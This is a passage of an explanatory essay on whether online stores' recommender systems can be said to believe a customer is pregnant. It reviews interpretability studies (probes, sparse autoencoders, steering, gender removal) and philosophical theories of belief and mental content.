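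The best-known result of this kind comes from *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which fitted a linear model to the Facebook likes of volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. The model's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56 on average. Ratings by a Facebook friend correlated with them at 0.49, though the friends used a much shorter questionnaire. A later meta-analysis by Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018) found lower correlations between online traces and personality, from 0.29 to 0.40 depending on the trait. The 2015 model learned from personality scores, which engineers don't need to build a recommender. The result shows that personality can be estimated from likes, but not whether Facebook's ranking ever used that information.

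### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for a trait that somebody already has labels for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that turns an embedding into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. In the version that Kozaczuk and colleagues used, the steps are

feature values: w = ReLU(W₁u + b)

rebuilt embedding: û = W₂w

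quantity to minimise: ‖û − u‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

Here u is the original embedding, W₁, W₂ and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the last line grows when the rebuilt embedding is inaccurate. The second grows when the network uses many features or large values, and λ sets how heavily this second term counts.

Each feature has a direction, which is the list of numbers it adds to the rebuilt embedding. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0) for baby goods, (0, 1) for gardening and (0.6, 0.8) for pets. A customer's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild it perfectly as 0.6 of baby goods plus 0.8 of gardening, or as 1.0 of pets. The feature values add up to 1.4 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so training favours pets. If the customer buys nappies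 and seed trays and has no animals, the pets description is wrong, but the training objective does not count this as an error.

Researchers name the features after training, using different methods. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared features with known facts about films. Their recommender used 64 internal numbers at each step of a viewing history, which they rewrote as 2,048 features. The feature that best matched horror had a correlation of 0.71 with the genre label, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best match was 0.64 for science fiction and 0.29 for crime. Across 19 genres, the best matches averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the original 64 numbers. Other features tracked Japanese anime, the *Star Wars* series or films from the 1980s, even though the recommender had received no titles, languages or dates.

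Kozaczuk's team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to name the features. For each feature, they showed it the purchases of ten customers with high values and ten with a value of zero, and asked what the first group had in common. The model returned a name such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", a one-sentence description and a confidence score. The team excluded features with a score below 0.6 from later searches.

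### Behavioural modes

Kozaczuk and colleagues claim that a user embedding is approximately a sum of a few "behavioural modes", such as dog lover or new parent:

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is the average embedding of the purchases typical of one mode, and each w is that mode's share of the person's behaviour. If dog lover is (1, 0) and new parent is (0.2, 0.9), a customer who is 70 per cent dog lover and 30 per cent new parent has the embedding

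0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.2, 0.9) = (0.76, 0.27)

This follows directly if people's purchases come from a few modes and the system just averages the embeddings of what they bought. For transformers such as SASRec, it is a conjecture, which the team tested on invented shoppers.

Language models generated 75 modes, such as new parent and sous vide cook, and purchase histories for 100,000 imaginary customers. Each customer had two to six modes, plus 5 to 20 per cent of unrelated purchases. The researchers trained a SASRec recommender on the histories, averaged its internal numbers for each customer and gave the averages to an autoencoder with 300 features. They counted a mode as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the mode's direction, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 modes, or 97 per cent. The best older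 method they tried on the same averages recovered 59 per cent.

The results for individual customers were weaker. The average match between each customer's true mix of modes and the mix that the features gave was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best possible linear reading of the same embeddings, which used the true answers, reached 0.78. So an analyst could find a new-parent direction among the customers and still misjudge how far a particular customer lay along it. The test also used customers built out of modes, so it shows that the method can find modes where they exist but is no evidence that real shoppers are made of them.

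The team studied real shoppers using 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 people in the United States, who had also answered a survey about events in their lives. They counted each person's purchases in 1,864 product categories over six-month periods, compressed the counts to 128 numbers and trained an autoencoder with 512 features, of which about 23 were active at a time. To find new parents, they described the audience in ordinary words, without giving the system labels for which shoppers had become parents. A second language model scored every feature's name for relevance from 0 to 10, and the program ranked people by their values on the features that scored at least 5.

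Averaged over two searches, one for new parents and one for people who had moved house, the top of the ranking contained 5.30 times as many people who reported the event as a random selection would. The AUROC was 0.715. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reported the event ranks above a randomly chosen one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

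These were the more favourable events. The team left out others in the survey, including divorce and changing jobs, because too few people reported them or they did not show up in the categories people bought. The searches also used purchases from 2021 onwards to find events reported for 2021, so they could pick up a new parent's nappies, whereas Target was trying to spot a pregnancy months before the birth.

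### How many of the flagged people are new parents

A figure like 5.30 sounds impressive until one asks how many of the flagged people really had a new baby. The measure is called lift:

lift = share of flagged people who are correct ÷ share of everyone who would be correct

Kozaczuk's team do not report the lift for new parents separately, but a minimum can be calculated from the figures they do give. Of the 4,373 people in this test, 226, or 5.2 per cent, had become parents, and 21.5 per cent had moved. Each search flagged as many people as had reported the event. Even a perfect search for movers would have had a lift of only 1/0.215 = 4.65. The two lifts average 5.30 and so sum to 10.60, which means the lift for new parents was at least 10.60 − 4.65 = 5.95. At least 5.95 × 5.2 per cent, or about 31 per cent, of the people flagged as new parents were therefore correctly flagged. If the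 search for movers did no better than chance, about half were.

Of the 226 people the search flagged as new parents, only 70 (31 per cent) were, and it missed another 156 who were. This is far better than chance, but much less accurate than we would accept from a person who claimed to know who the new parents were.

When a trait is rarer, the same lift means that a smaller share of flags is correct. Suppose a store has 10,000 customers, 3 per cent of whom are new parents. If it flags 300 people with a lift of 5.30, then 5.30 × 3 per cent, or about 16 per cent, of the flags are correct. The store has flagged about 48 new parents and 252 other people.

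Many of those others may have good reason to buy baby goods. In the same data, 839 of 4,085 shoppers, about one in five, bought baby products in the later periods, roughly four times the share who reported becoming parents in 2021. The periods do not match exactly, but the gap suggests that a feature tracking baby purchases will also pick up grandparents, friends and parents of older toddlers.

### Doubts about what the tools find

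A probe may combine pieces of information that the recommender never combines. As Resheff and colleagues note, earlier researchers had inferred people's demographics from raw viewing histories. A powerful enough classifier could do the same with almost any compressed version of the history, and its success would be evidence about the classifier and the data. Researchers usually address this by keeping the probe simple. Resheff's probe used only weighted sums of the numbers representing the user, and a dot product is also a weighted sum. Any information such a probe can read is therefore at least in a form that a simple ranking formula could use.

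Autoencoders raise a different worry, because they can do surprisingly well with random feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Kozaczuk and colleagues discuss, found that autoencoders with feature directions fixed at random values could match fully trained ones on language models, provided there were far more features than internal numbers. With enough random directions, some will lie close to any direction one might look for. Kozaczuk's team tested a slightly looser variant on the imaginary shoppers. It matched the trained autoencoder only when they compressed the embeddings into very few numbers, such as 16 for 300 features. They didn't run the comparison for the real shoppers, where there were four features per number, so their answer to the worry rests on the imaginary shoppers alone.

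This objection applies more strongly to the horror feature. Klenitskiy and colleagues had 32 features for every internal number, a higher ratio than the one at which the random variant did about as well. They compared their features with the original 64 numbers, but the best of 2,048 candidates has an advantage over the best of 64. A comparison with 2,048 random directions would have been more informative.

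In the Amazon study, the language model that named the features was told to infer who the customers were, including their stage of life, from the categories they bought. A feature that responds to nappies and wipes is therefore likely to get a name like "new parents" even if half the buyers aren't new parents. To check whether the results depended on the choice of model, Kozaczuk's team had another one, Llama 3.3, rename the features. The new names were similar, and the lift stayed within 6 per cent of its old value on at least six of the eight searches. But the autoencoder's lead over its closest rival on life events fell from 0.32 to about 0.03, so part of that lead had come from the naming. Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence that a name is right, since both may make the same assumptions about people who buy nappies. The survey is a better check, because the shoppers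 themselves reported whether they had become parents.

A feature can be labelled as a taste when it mainly reflects how much someone uses the service. Kozaczuk's team found features in the film data that tracked how many films a person had watched, and they relabelled these before running any searches. They also searched for people by age, gender and occupation, which no part of the method had been given. The average AUROC was 0.58 or 0.60, depending on the recommender, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

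### From readable to used

Suppose a probe or an autoencoder has found a real new-parent direction in the store's embeddings. In matrix factorisation it is easy to work out what that direction does to the ranking. Take the customer with the embedding (0.76, 0.27), of which 0.3 × (0.2, 0.9) = (0.06, 0.27) is the new-parent part. Let a pram have the embedding (0.1, 0.8) and a dog bed (0.9, 0). Removing the new-parent part leaves (0.70, 0), and the scores change as follows:

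pram: 0.76 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.29, falling to 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07

dog bed: 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.68, falling to 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63

The pram loses three-quarters of its score and the dog bed hardly any. In this small system the ranking clearly uses the new-parent part.

If every embedding had a third number that was high for pregnant customers and zero for every product, a probe could read pregnancy from it perfectly. The number would still never change the ranking, because the system would multiply it by zero each time. A large neural network has many more ways to carry information that its later steps don't use.

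A system can also store explicit labels that its ranking doesn't use. X, for example, keeps tallies of left-leaning and right-leaning posts, but they apparently do not affect its feed. For system C, the Spotify test with a stranger's profile already provides some direct evidence that the ranking uses the profile.

### Removing gender from the record

One way to test for use is to train a recommender that cannot carry the information and see how much worse it ranks. During training, a second network called the adversary tries to predict each user's gender from the user's numbers. The adversary changes its own numbers to reduce its errors, while the training program changes the user's numbers to increase them. In the version from Resheff and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply the method to recommenders, each step is

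new user numbers = old user numbers − α × (slope of ranking error − λ × slope of gender-prediction error)

The slopes measure how each error would change if the user's numbers changed slightly. The step size is set by α, and λ sets how strongly the training tries to make gender harder to predict from those numbers. With λ = 0, this is an ordinary recommender.

Ganhör's team applied the same idea to their film and music recommender, then froze the trained model and fitted a new probe to see whether gender was still readable. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to gender and age together. The table gives the results for gender. NDCG measures ranking quality from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user chose appear near the top.

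| | Gender readable before | Gender readable after | NDCG of the ordinary model | NDCG after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganhör and colleagues, films | 0.707 | 0.572 | 0.621 at its best, 0.591 at the end of training | 0.593 |
| Ganhör and colleagues, music | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.211 at its best, 0.206 at the end of training | 0.206 |
| Escobedo and colleagues, films | 0.698 | 0.571 | 0.627 | 0.612 |
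| Escobedo and colleagues, music | 0.670 | 0.528 | 0.475 | 0.459 |

In the 2022 experiment, whether removing gender information made the ranking worse depends on which version of the ordinary model is used for comparison. The ordinary model ranked best early in training, then became slightly worse as it overfitted its training data. The researchers chose the gender-removing model at the point where the adversary did worst, which was usually near the end. That model ranked no worse than the ordinary model at the end of training, but it ranked 4.5 per cent worse on films than the ordinary model at its best, which is the comparison an engineer would use to decide what to deploy. The losses in the newer study were 2 to 3 per cent.

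Both experiments suggest that gender was largely unnecessary for recommending films and music to these users, but they do not show that the ordinary models ignored it. The models that could not use gender were newly trained, and they may have performed well by learning to rely more on finer differences in taste.

The removal was also incomplete. A balanced accuracy of 0.57 is above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and on both datasets Ganhör's fresh probes consistently recovered more gender information than the adversary had during training. The newer film result varied a lot across five splits of the data, with a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. Some of the remaining ranking quality could therefore depend on the remaining gender information. Age was partly separate from gender. When Escobedo's team used the older method to remove only age from the film model, gender remained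 almost as readable as before, at 0.693.

### Steering

Steering changes the information inside the original model and leaves everything else unchanged. Klenitskiy and colleagues paused their film recommender partway through its calculation, rewrote its internal numbers as features, set one feature to a value they chose, rebuilt the internal numbers from the features and let the calculation finish. If the recommendations change, the later steps of the calculation respond to that feature.

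One user's list consisted mainly of action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films, and setting it to 5 made every film on the list science fiction. Many of these were also action films or thrillers, so the list still reflected the user's other tastes. Across all users, the chosen genre's share of the list rose steadily as the researchers raised its feature. Settings between −2 and 2 mostly reduced ranking quality by less than 10 per cent, while settings beyond 5 in either direction could reduce it much more.

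Some of these settings never occur in normal use, because feature values can't be negative, and 5 is higher than almost any value in the real data. A big effect at 5 shows that the feature can move the ranking. Setting the feature to zero is a fairer test of whether it normally moves the ranking, because zero is an ordinary value and just removes the feature's contribution. When the researchers did this for a user whose whole list was science fiction, only some of the films disappeared, and it took a value of −2 to remove them all. The feature had contributed to the list, but other parts of the model were also producing science fiction recommendations.

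Steering can also show that a feature has been mislabeled. In a second recommender, based on BERT4Rec, the feature that correlated best with Westerns had a correlation of only 0.16, which was already a reason to doubt the label. Steering it increased recommendations of war films and hardly affected Westerns. The researchers concluded that it was a war feature and that the autoencoder had learned no useful feature for Westerns.

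Directions found by probes can also steer the recommendations. The same researchers trained linear probes on genre labels and shifted the model's internal numbers along the resulting directions. The probes matched the genres much better than the autoencoder's features did, with an average correlation of 0.7 against 0.44, but for most genres steering with either had about the same effect on the recommendations. This effect is the best reply to the worry that the genre information comes from the probe rather than the model, since a direction that existed only in the probe would not change the ranking.

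However, these features describe films. The horror feature activates where a horror film appears in a viewing history, and nobody tested whether any feature tracks a fact about the viewer, such as being a teenager or having small children.

Alfasi and colleagues studied something closer to a personal trait. They trained an autoencoder with 50 features on the item embeddings of their Amazon Fashion recommender, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave six of the features names related to women's products. Multiplying those six by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52. The test covered 50 users with 50 recommendations each, so one percentage point is 25 products out of 2,500, and the paper gives no margin of error for the change. Weakening the features made bras and lingerie less common and jeans more common. The researchers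 concluded that the features reflect particular kinds of women's clothing rather than a general label for gender.

None of these studies ran the test needed for the pregnant customer's case. The Amazon features that identified new parents describe people, but they came from compressed purchase counts that no recommender was using for ranking. The test would be to find such a feature in a shop's live recommender, set it to zero for the customers who have it, and see whether prams rank lower on their pages.

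## Whether the record amounts to a belief

Suppose someone ran this test on the online store and prams did drop down the page. The store's record would then contain a feature that carries information about pregnancy and affects the ranking. Suppose the feature's value for a customer is 0.9. That number could mean that she will click on prams, that she likes prams or that she is pregnant. If she were shopping for her pregnant sister and not pregnant herself, she would still click on prams, but she might or might not like them.

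A belief has to be about something specific, because otherwise nothing determines whether it is true. In philosophy, a state's content is what it represents as true. The store can believe that the customer is pregnant only if something gives a state like the 0.9 that content rather than one of the others.

### Identical clicks for different reasons

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give an example of two users who can't be told apart from the record. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. The platform recommends the same three articles about student politics to both, and both click on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos. The system could well be in the same state for both. If it recommends an article on federal politics next, it will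 make the same prediction for each, although Alice is more likely to click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a model of recommendation needs a separate variable for interests that a user's behaviour doesn't reveal. The system in their example may still have a belief about Bob's interests. A doctor who sees the same symptoms in two patients may believe that both have flu and be wrong about one of them. But her belief is about flu for reasons that don't depend on these two patients, such as what she learned at medical school and what she would conclude from a negative test. There would have to be similar reasons for the recommender's state to mean "interested in politics" rather than "will click on this sort of article".

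More data would distinguish Alice from Bob. A platform that logged reading time, for example, might record that Bob looks at the photo and leaves. But its state would still be the same for some other pair of users, such as a pregnant woman and a designer of baby clothes who buy the same things.

### Information and function

One tradition starts from the information that a state carries, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) summarises the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition: a state carries the information that p only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. In the invented figures used earlier, buying unscented lotion raised the probability of pregnancy from 0.02 to 0.11, so by Dretske's standard it does not carry the information that the customer is pregnant, and the store's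 feature has no content. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. The purchase then carries information about pregnancy, but also about dry skin, pregnant sisters and future clicks on prams, which gives the feature far too much content.

Dretske held that a mental state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the subject learned to use it. The state still represents that thing if it later occurs when the thing is absent. A recommender also has a training period, but at the end of it the store's feature is correlated with both pregnancy and clicks on prams. One reason to think the feature represents clicks is that the training program corrected it only when a prediction about clicks or purchases was wrong.

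Other accounts rely on function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a thing's function is roughly what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected it for. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state with the function of detecting cats can misrepresent a piece of paper blowing down the street as a cat.

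Ruth Millikan's version distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the example of a monkey that produces an alarm call and others that respond to it. The call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. In system A, which stores only learned numbers, the producer is the software that computes the customer's embedding, and the consumer is the ranking. By the standard that shaped the ranking, putting a pram at the top succeeds if she clicks on it or buys it, so the 0.9 means roughly "she will click on prams". The consumers of Target's score were its marketers, and their mailing was appropriate if the woman was pregnant. The same number could therefore have different contents in two companies that use it differently.

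Nicholas Shea's account makes a stronger case that the store's feature represents pregnancy. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by Harding, describes the account as follows. A component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property, and this information helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilised. Suppose the feature makes the software recommend prams, folic acid tablets and maternity dresses more, and wine less. Pregnancy would explain why one number works for all four products, but a liking for prams wouldn't. Someone could reply that the correlation between the feature and the clicks is enough to explain how the software works, and that pregnancy explains only the customers' behaviour.

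At least one system has come to represent something absent from its training data. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could nevertheless use a probe to read from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A recommender trained on clicks might similarly come to represent pregnancy. However, the position on an Othello board determines exactly which moves are legal, whereas pregnancy only makes some purchases more likely. Training therefore pushes a recommender less strongly to track pregnancy.

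### A credit score of 550

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman, Lucie, who applies online for a mortgage. Software called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. The bank tells her that 550 measures how creditworthy she is, but she wants to know what makes it mean that. The answer seems to lie in the software's history. Programmers trained a general neural network on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. With other training data, the same network might have estimated people's political affiliation or favourite films. When Lucie points to a number in the middle of the calculation, 13,483, the bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

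Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist theory, in which content depends on a system's connections to the outside world, including its causal history. SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk partly because training connected them with human judgements of credit risk. They also argue that existing externalist theories assume too many features peculiar to humans and must be made more abstract to apply to software.

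On this approach, Target's score is about pregnancy because Pole trained the model on women who had given their due dates. The same goes for system B, the version of the store with explicit labels, if it learned its labels from similar data. In system C, which keeps a written profile, the words "expecting a baby" are about pregnancy because English speakers have long used them that way. System A's training history connects its numbers with clicks and purchases, so it supports the more modest view that the numbers are about those.

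The theory leaves some of the original ambiguity. SmartCredit learned to match the assessors, so 550 might mean "an assessor would have scored her at 550" rather than anything about her ability to repay. Target's score might likewise mean "she shops like women who join baby registries". According to a review of *Making AI Intelligible*, the book also builds on the premise that AI systems' linguistic outputs seem to mean the same as the corresponding human ones. That premise is plausible for a credit score or a sentence in a profile, but a value such as 0.71 in a user embedding has no human counterpart.

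### Tests for representation

Harding wanted conditions that researchers could test without first choosing between these theories. Her conditions are that a pattern of internal numbers carries information about a property, that the system uses that information to perform its task, and that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Researchers can use probes to test the first condition and steering to test the second.

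The possibility of error is the hardest condition for system A to meet. In Harding's terms, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. When a customer is shopping for her sister, the feature is high, prams go to the top of the page, and she buys one. If the feature means that she is pregnant, it is wrong, but the ranking did what engineers trained it to do, and no later correction will lower the feature. If it means that she will click on prams, it is right, and training would have corrected it had she ignored them. System A can therefore clearly make errors about clicks, but it is much harder to find a sense in which it makes errors about pregnancy.

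*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out. Even if that is correct, belief needs the condition, because saying that the store believes the customer is pregnant implies that the store is mistaken if she isn't.

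Passing all three tests would not mean the store has beliefs. Harding applies them to components of a system, and a component can represent things that the whole system has no beliefs about. For example, parts of a person's visual system represent the edges of objects, even if the person has no beliefs about those edges.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that we could attribute beliefs to a system without settling what happens inside it. People who play against a chess computer predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and recognises the threats on the board, since nobody could follow the program step by step. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance and contrasted it with the design stance, which predicts what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has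 them predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a similar definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The main attraction of this view is that it matches how we attribute beliefs to one another without inspecting anyone's brain.

A customer who thinks "the store believes I'm pregnant and wants to sell me things" will correctly expect prams, cots and maternity dresses, even if she has never heard of embeddings. But "it ranks products by predicted clicks and purchases" is just as short and predicts the same page. It also does better when the two explanations give different predictions, as they did for Gillian Brockell. After a stillbirth, the belief explanation predicts that the prams will disappear, while the click explanation predicts that they will stay until the customer's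 clicks and purchases lower the system's estimates. Someone defending the belief explanation can say that the store still believes she is pregnant, but usually only after seeing that the prams are still there.

The usual objection to Dennett is that good predictions don't guarantee the right kind of inner process. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and looks up the next one. We could predict it well by treating it as intelligent, but it seems to have no thoughts. One could build the same kind of table for a shop, listing products for every possible purchase history, and it would produce the same pages as system A.

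Smolin and Wilder turned the predictive idea into an experiment on language models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will have the higher average result. For every case they asked a model for 16 outputs. Some were estimates of probability and the others were decisions, such as whether to order the test or take a bet. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1 from some of the outputs, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision the formula is

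logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), and the researchers fit α and β separately for each decision. Suppose a language model at the store decides whether to recommend pregnancy vitamins, with α = 1.39 and β = 2. If z is 0.11, the chance of a recommendation is about 0.06. If z is 0.6, it is 0.90. The two outcomes are equally likely when z is one third.

One number was enough to predict the most capable models well. When used to pick which of two cases had the higher output, it had a success rate between 0.8 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to require a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to act on an equivalent probability threshold, an inconsistency that largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the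 models have beliefs.

System A couldn't be tested this way because it only scores products. In system B, the number behind the "expecting a baby" label would be more informative if the store used the label for many decisions, such as choosing prams, withholding wine advertisements, sending advice about folic acid and timing its offers by trimester. A researcher could then use "it believes she is pregnant" to predict things that no single click estimate predicts. In system C, a researcher could put questions like Smolin and Wilder's to the language model that reads the profile, though their experiment did not include a recommender.

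### A pattern of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions. A woman who believes she is pregnant tends to say so when a doctor asks, turn down wine, feel surprised at a negative test and conclude that she will need leave from work. No single disposition is essential. Someone who has only part of the pattern is in an in-between state, and we describe her most accurately by saying which dispositions she has. The account handles some familiar human cases well, such as that of a man who sincerely says women are as competent as men but keeps ignoring his female colleagues.

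System A has one disposition that fits the pattern, which is to rank baby products higher. System B has a few more if several parts of the store read the label. The language model in system C can also answer questions about the customer, infer that she may soon need a car seat and revise the profile after new evidence. But Schwitzgebel's pattern also includes experiences, such as the feeling of surprise, and nothing in the store's behaviour shows that it has any.

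Critics object that dispositions seem to be effects of a belief rather than part of it. We say that the woman turns down wine because she believes she is pregnant, and this seems to explain little if her belief partly consists in being disposed to turn down wine. Defenders can reply that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. This reply is less satisfying for software, because engineers can inspect it for the state that produces the behaviour.

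### Representations that do the work of beliefs

On representational accounts, to believe that a customer is pregnant is to have an internal representation with that content that combines with other states in reasoning and guides behaviour. Because it combines with other states, the same belief can lead to quite different actions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a representation in a language model to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

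Accuracy means being right about questions where we would expect the system to have true beliefs. For example, the online store should do well on customers who have joined its baby registry. A good score isn't enough, because the representation may track something that merely correlates with the truth in the test data. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" to be true. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A pregnancy probe could fail in a similar way if the analyst tested it on mothers and childless customers but left out grandparents and midwives.

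Coherence means that the attitudes fit together logically and that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them. If the store gives "she is pregnant" a probability of 0.11, it should give "she is not pregnant" 0.89. System A has nothing that corresponds to "not", "and" or "if", so the requirement barely applies to it. System B can violate the requirement when separate classifiers estimate each label. One might output 0.6 for "expecting a baby" and another 0.7 for "expecting twins", although every woman expecting twins is expecting a baby. Engineers can correct such conflicts, but few people would say that the store had then revised its beliefs.

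Uniformity requires a system to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that someone who has learned to decode its beliefs about cities can also decode its beliefs about numbers. System B largely meets this requirement because it writes all its labels in the same format. System A may have one direction for baby products and another for dogs, but it has no general marker that distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it takes to be false. Even language models have trouble with uniformity, as research that Herrmann and Levinstein cite found different directions for truth in positive and negative sentences about cities.

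The use criterion requires the representation to influence the output in the way that a belief would. In the paper's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If a researcher shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that the state functioned as a belief. For the store, turning down the pregnancy feature should affect every recommendation that depends on pregnancy, including those for products unsuitable for pregnant women, rather than just reduce recommendations for prams.

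These requirements are partly about what is useful to researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as pragmatic and accept that it departs from some popular accounts of belief. One objection is that a believer's thoughts don't have to be easy for others to decode. A dog might believe that its owner is at the door even if no brain scan could find a uniform code for dogs' beliefs. A recommender that fails on uniformity may therefore still have beliefs, but its failure on coherence counts more strongly against that.

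### Grasping that one might be wrong

Donald Davidson set a stricter standard, holding that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be false. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing. For Davidson, the man's surprise involves recognising that his belief was false. A creature with no idea that beliefs can be false could react to the empty pocket, but it would not be surprised in this sense, and in Davidson's view it would not have had a belief at all.

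Systems A and B fail this test. When the customer ignores a pram, the program calculates an error and changes some numbers, but nothing in it represents the earlier number as mistaken. Adding a measure of uncertainty, such as the Beta distributions described earlier, doesn't give the software the idea of being wrong. A language model in system C can output "I may have misread these purchases, since they could be presents". Philosophers disagree about whether it understands that sentence or only produces words that fit the context.

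The main objection to Davidson is that his standard excludes too much. A one-year-old who looks for a toy where she last saw it seems to believe it is there, although psychologists generally don't credit children of that age with an explicit understanding of false belief. Most people would also say that a dog waiting at the door has a belief. If they are right, systems A and B may still lack beliefs, but for other reasons.

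### What a language model adds

The profile in system C contains the phrase "may be expecting a baby". The phrase is no more a belief than a sentence in a library book is. The best candidate for a believer is the language model while it reads the profile and ranks the products.

Recent philosophical papers disagree about whether such a model has beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's use of Millikan's theory. On his view, a language model's words are about the world because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper objects that this would give the words a meaning without showing that the model has any mental state. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest form of the opposite view. It argues that we can attribute beliefs and desires to language models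 as we do to animals, without assuming that theirs are exactly like ours. For the store, this would mean a state with some of the functions of a belief about the customer and perhaps none of the concern that usually accompanies one.

A belief of this kind might not last long. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several separate times and estimate a probability after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the estimate. If system C reasons before it ranks, it could therefore treat a pregnancy as likely on the customer's morning visit and as doubtful in the afternoon, even though the customer's profile had not changed.

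Li, Shi and Deng (2025), in *RecToM*, tested how well language models follow what people believe and want. They wrote 20,524 questions about 336 dialogues in which one person recommends films to another. For the belief questions, a model had to work out what the recommender thought about the other person's attitude to a film, including whether that person had seen it. Humans answered 97 per cent of these correctly. The five models averaged 69 per cent across two ways of prompting, and the best result was 79 per cent. Guessing would have scored 14 per cent. The models averaged 86 per cent on whether the person was likely to watch a film, against 98 for humans, but only 28 per cent on the detailed intention behind a recommender's remark, against 64 for humans.

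The models had particular trouble judging whether a proposed next move in the conversation would be effective. They answered "yes" about 93 per cent of the time and missed nearly every case where the right answer was "no". Their accuracy was about 35 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model with this bias would be unreliable at checking its own profile of a user, since it might answer "yes" to "she is expecting a baby" as readily as to "she is buying presents".

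These results come from models reading transcripts of other people's conversations. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Even a high score would not settle whether a system has beliefs, because Dennett's, Schwitzgebel's and Davidson's accounts of belief all require more than accurate reports of what a customer believes.

### The three systems compared

The table applies each account to the claim that the store believes the customer is pregnant.

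| Account | System A: learned numbers | System B: labels or probabilities | System C: written profile and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories of content | Probably about clicks; about pregnancy only if that best explains how the ranking succeeds | About pregnancy, given how people defined or trained the label | About pregnancy, given the ordinary meaning of the words |
| Harding's tests | Information and use are testable; error about pregnancy is hard to establish | Passes if the ranking uses the label | Passes if the model relies on the profile |
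| Dennett | No advantage over "it ranks by predicted clicks" | Some advantage if one label guides many kinds of decision | Probably a real advantage with a capable model |
| Schwitzgebel | One relevant disposition | A few | Many, but no evidence of the feelings |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | May meet use; fails coherence and uniformity | Uniform, with measurable accuracy; coherent only if engineers make it so | Could meet all four to some degree |
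| Davidson | No | No | Disputed |

None of the accounts gives much support to the claim that system A believes the customer is pregnant. System B has a state with that content, but unless many other processes depend on the state, it works more like an entry in a card index than a belief. The case for belief is strongest for system C, and it depends on which language model the system uses.

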